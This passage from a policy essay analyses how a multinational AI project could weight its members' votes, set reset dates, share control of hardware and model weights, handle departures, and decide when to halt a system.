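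A yearly reset ends A's majority without a vote. A then needs the support of B, or of two of the smaller members, to pass an ordinary decision. It keeps its veto over major decisions by two-thirds of a percentage point, since blocking takes more than 33.3 percent of the votes.

Under an 85 percent threshold, a yearly reset gives A and B vetoes at the start, and C gains one later. If the five members ended up with equal shares, each would have a veto and the project would need unanimity. A threshold that protects one large founder can therefore deadlock a small project as its members' shares become more equal. New members would reduce the number of vetoes by pushing more of the old members below 15 percent.

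The capped reset never gives anyone a veto, and the project's ability to act changes little as shares shift. However, A would begin by paying 52 percent of the costs for 40 percent of the votes, and a founder that could build the system alone might refuse those terms. The override also works badly with a very high threshold. At 85 percent, no three members could pass a decision at either date, so every decision would need four members and the weights would make no difference.

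### What should earn votes

Members have to agree on what counts as a contribution. According to Forethought's survey, commodity organisations usually weight votes by imports or exports. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, weights them by contributions to the project. The European Union has about 45 percent of ITER's votes, but members must agree unanimously to change how they share the costs.

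An AI project needs several inputs, and members could inflate any of them.

| Basis for votes | How a member could inflate it | Why its value could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Overpricing equipment it supplies instead of cash | The project can't buy enough chips at any price |
| Computing power | Counting old or idle chips | Newer chips or better methods do more with less |
| Data | Adding duplicates or poor material | The model has already learned from it |
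| Staff | Sending many people instead of good ones | AI takes over their work |
| Use | Running pointless tasks | Members find cheaper systems elsewhere |

The measured growth in a member's computing power depends on the unit used. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of Google's TPU chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Votes based on the number of chips would have reflected only part of that increase.

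The choice between two measures of computing power matters even more. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its basic computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Suppose two members start out equal, and one grows at these rates while the other adds nothing. The growing member would have 72 percent of the votes if they were based on basic computing capacity, and 82 percent if they were based on capacity to run agents. Each member would argue for the measure that gave it more votes, as IMF members do over their quota formula.

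Staff may be the input most likely to lose value. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. If member E's 8 percent of contributions consisted entirely of researchers, and AI could do their work for a quarter of the price, E's contribution would be worth only about 2 percent of the new total. A formula that gave staff a fixed weight would still give E its old votes.

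Each year, the project could value every contribution at the price it would otherwise have to pay for it. An input that lost value would then lose votes without a new negotiation. But some contributions, such as an export licence or a promise not to supply a rival, have no market price. Members would also hesitate to offer something that might soon earn them no votes. A guaranteed minimum of votes, like the IMF's basic votes, would reduce that risk.

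A member can later stop paying money or lending chips, but it can't take back what a model has already learned from its data. A member that contributes data therefore has most of its bargaining power before it hands the data over, and would want its votes guaranteed in advance.

Intelsat's 1971 rules billed members more as their use rose and measured that use over six months. They did not count members that had paid charges for fewer than 90 days of that period, so a short burst of traffic did not earn a member votes. In an AI project, a member could inflate its use by having software send requests, unless each request cost enough to discourage this. Votes based on use would also go to the members that depended most on the system and so had the most to lose from halting it.

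### How often to reset the votes

Some measures of AI change greatly in the five years between reviews at the IMF or the World Bank. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks.

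Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on the AI industry, measure the growth in computing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at three times a year.

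| Measure | Growth in one year | Growth in five years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 10 times | About 100,000 times |
| Total computing capacity | 3.3 times | About 390 times |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2.5 times | About 100 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | About 1,000 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | About 240 times |

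The last column shows how out of date a five-year-old measurement could be. It is unreliable as a forecast, because few trends this steep last five years.

Fast growth changes members' shares only if some members grow faster than others. If A's spending tripled every year and B's quadrupled, the ratio between them would go from 52:18 to 34:30 in about three and a quarter years. That whole change could happen between two five-yearly reviews. Even with a yearly reset, votes could lag far behind contributions. If A added no computing power for a year while the other four grew at Emberson's rate, A's share of the total would fall from 52 to about 25 percent, but A would keep 52 percent of the votes until the reset.

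Basing votes on everything a member has ever paid in, instead of its latest contribution, would slow changes in voting shares only somewhat. When spending quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of all spending to date.

More frequent resets have drawbacks. Members would spend more time disputing the figures, and A might gain and lose its veto from one quarter to the next because its share would be so close to the threshold. Averaging contributions over several quarters would help. Intelsat similarly protected seats on its Board of Governors. In JAXA's text of the rules, a signatory kept its seat until the next annual calculation even if its share had fallen in the meantime.

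The members could instead hold a review after an important event, such as a large change in shares or a new AI capability. Shares are the easier trigger because AI capability is harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the trend's doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of a reanalysis. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the rate of growth METR measured, a review triggered by a particular task length could therefore come about four months early or late.

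Members may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI drives progress at twice the earlier rate. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. In a shared project, a member whose votes depended on such a finding would have a strong reason to dispute it.

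### When interim weights expire

An expiry date makes members negotiate, but what happens if they fail to agree matters more than the date. The charter of the five-member project could provide for any of three outcomes:

| If there is no new agreement | Who benefits from delay |
|---|---|
| The old weights continue | A, which keeps 52 percent of the votes |
| Votes follow current contributions | Mainly B, which rises from 18 to 30 percent |
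| The project ends | Whoever can best continue alone |

Intelsat's 1964 agreement provided for the first outcome. The United States still accepted new terms, but for reasons that a leading AI power might not share.

Every member would lose something if the project ended, but a member with the trained model and the data centres would lose much less than the others, so it would be under less pressure to agree. It could wait for the deadline and then offer to let the others back in on its own terms. Under the second outcome, nobody would have to start from nothing, and A would know in advance how many votes it stood to lose. A capped reset could serve the same purpose and would also deny A a veto.

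A late date for settling the permanent terms, as in MacAskill's draft treaty, may come after the main decisions. An early date risks having members settle those terms before they know which contributions will matter.

### Decisions to start and decisions to stop

A veto over every important decision lets one member block the training of a dangerous system, but it also lets one member keep such a system running by blocking a halt. If the five-member project used a yearly reset and required 85 percent for all important decisions, A or B could block a halt from the start, and C could too later on.

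MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include halting a model, so on paper the United States could decide alone whether to halt one, although the switches he proposes would give the other founders a way to act. Forethought argues in a note on his design that even being able to pause development for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

One remedy is to let a small number of members halt a system, regardless of how many votes they hold. The table below shows the trade-off for the five members, assuming that each has a 2 percent chance every month of calling for a halt by mistake and a 60 percent chance of recognising a real danger.

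| Members needed for a halt | Chance of a mistaken halt within a year | Chance of halting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70 percent | 99 percent |
| Two | 5 percent | 91 percent |
| Three | 0.1 percent | 68 percent |
| Four | Almost zero | 34 percent |

With these invented figures, requiring two members to call a halt avoids most mistakes and still catches most dangers. The calculation assumes that members judge independently. If they all relied on the same reports from the company running the system, they would tend to miss the same dangers, and the chance of a halt would be lower than calculated.

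Members could also abuse the power to halt by using it to extract money or votes. A time limit would make this harder. For example, a halt by two members might last two weeks unless a larger group extended it. Two weeks is about an eighth of METR's doubling time, so a mistaken halt would do fairly little harm unless a rival was very close behind. The danger might take longer than two weeks to understand, though, and two-thirds of the votes would be hard to get for an extension. A simple majority would make more sense, although at the start A could then block an extension alone. Requiring the agreement of any three of the five members instead would avoid this.

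The members could instead make permission to run a system expire every month unless they renewed it. The system would then stop if they did nothing, or if any member with a veto over renewal used it. This is safer than a veto on stopping the system, but a member could threaten every month to withhold its consent.

Safety limits need similar treatment. A simple majority could tighten them, while loosening them might need four of the five members. Someone would have to decide whether a proposal tightened or loosened the limits, since a new test might be stricter about biological weapons and laxer about hacking. The members could leave this decision to a chairman whom a large majority could overrule, as Intelsat's Board did with procedural questions.

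Admitting or expelling a member should also be hard, because either changes every other member's share of the votes. A majority that could admit members easily might bring in friendly countries to overcome a blocking minority. But the members may need to suspend a country's access to the model quickly if that country has leaked the weights or broken a safety rule. They could let a small group impose a short suspension and require a much larger group to approve an expulsion.

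### When a vote would bind

A vote binds only if the losing member has to accept the result. If A hosts all the data centres and has the complete model, it can keep running the system even if the other four vote to halt it. Their votes would bind A only if they controlled something it needed, such as a switch, a share of the encryption keys or the supply of new chips.

The United States would start with most of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 percent in China. A contribution from an American company could therefore give the US government physical control that isn't reflected in any voting formula.

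Rapid growth lets the members change this without moving existing machines. If a project's capacity grew 3.3-fold each year, about 70 percent of its computing power after a year would be new. If A hosts everything now and the members build half of the new capacity elsewhere, A would host about 65 percent after one year and 55 percent after two. The members would have to agree on this before building began, because otherwise A could block any move once it held all the machines.

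The trained model is harder to share out than the data centres. A member that has copied it can run it on other machines, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Splitting the encrypted weights among members, as MacAskill suggests, protects the model while it is stored. But the machines that run it need the decrypted weights, so the members would also have to secure those machines against whoever hosts them.

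Secrecy could weaken the members' votes even if they shared control of the switches. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment, because that evidence could have helped other developers. A shared project would have similar reasons to limit what its members see.

None of this would matter for many ordinary decisions. A would have little reason to seize a data centre over a budget or an appointment, and would usually do better by keeping its partners' goodwill. A member would be most likely to defy a vote when the dispute was about a very powerful system, because doing so could then be worth losing the partnership.

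### Leaving the project

The members also need to know what happens when one of them leaves. Under Intelsat's 1964 terms, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, the others normally took over a departing member's quota in proportion to their own. If A left the five-member project while holding 34 percent, the other members' shares would rise to about 45, 24, 18 and 12 percent. B would gain a veto at a two-thirds threshold, and B, C and D would each have one at 85 percent. The charter could avoid this by lowering its thresholds when a large member left.

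Under the 1971 terms, a departing signatory lost its votes as soon as its country gave notice, though it normally still had to pay its share of commitments already made. Intelsat then repaid the signatory's share of the assets over time. The accounts valued the assets at original cost, minus depreciation and debts. This was workable for satellites, but an AI model could be worth far more than it cost to train, or almost nothing once a better one appeared.

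This would also make the yearly reset more contentious if members bought and sold shares at book value, as they did in Intelsat. Suppose the project had a book value of 100 billion dollars but was worth 500 billion. When A's share fell from 52 to 34 percent, it would receive 18 billion dollars for a stake worth 90 billion. A might accept fewer votes but not a loss of 72 billion dollars. The members could avoid this by basing votes on current contributions while letting each member keep the profit share its past payments had earned.

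If departing members can take a copy of the model, they may leave as soon as it becomes valuable, and each departure creates another developer that the project can't control. Without a copy, a small member that leaves may lose nearly everything, so threatening to leave will give it little influence. Even if the charter forbids it, a member that hosts the model will be able to keep a copy unless the others can prevent it. MacAskill's draft treaty contains no terms for leaving.

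### A lead that removes the need for partners

A's partners would lose bargaining power if its model became good enough to replace what they contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times around METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. However, faster progress may not widen a developer's lead, because its rivals may be speeding up too.

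Suppose the five-member project is worth 100 in total. At the start, A could secure 50 on its own and the other four could secure 30 together, so everyone can gain from cooperation. A year later, A has a model that would let it secure 85 alone, so it will demand at least 85, leaving the others with at most 15. They would have done better to stay out, unless the project gave them at least 15 in its first year. Lipscy's theory of outside options also suggests that A's votes would matter less than its ability to leave.

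The partners could protect themselves by taking their benefits early and supplying money, chips and data in stages. They could also insist on shared control of the hardware before A's model became that capable. A would object that staged contributions slow the project and leave it open to threats.

How long staged contributions would protect the other members depends partly on whether AI research runs short of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that research has already sped up about twofold without a shortage holding it back, though he still thinks one could slow it later. If that happens, A would still need members that could supply chips and data centres, even after it no longer needed their scientists.
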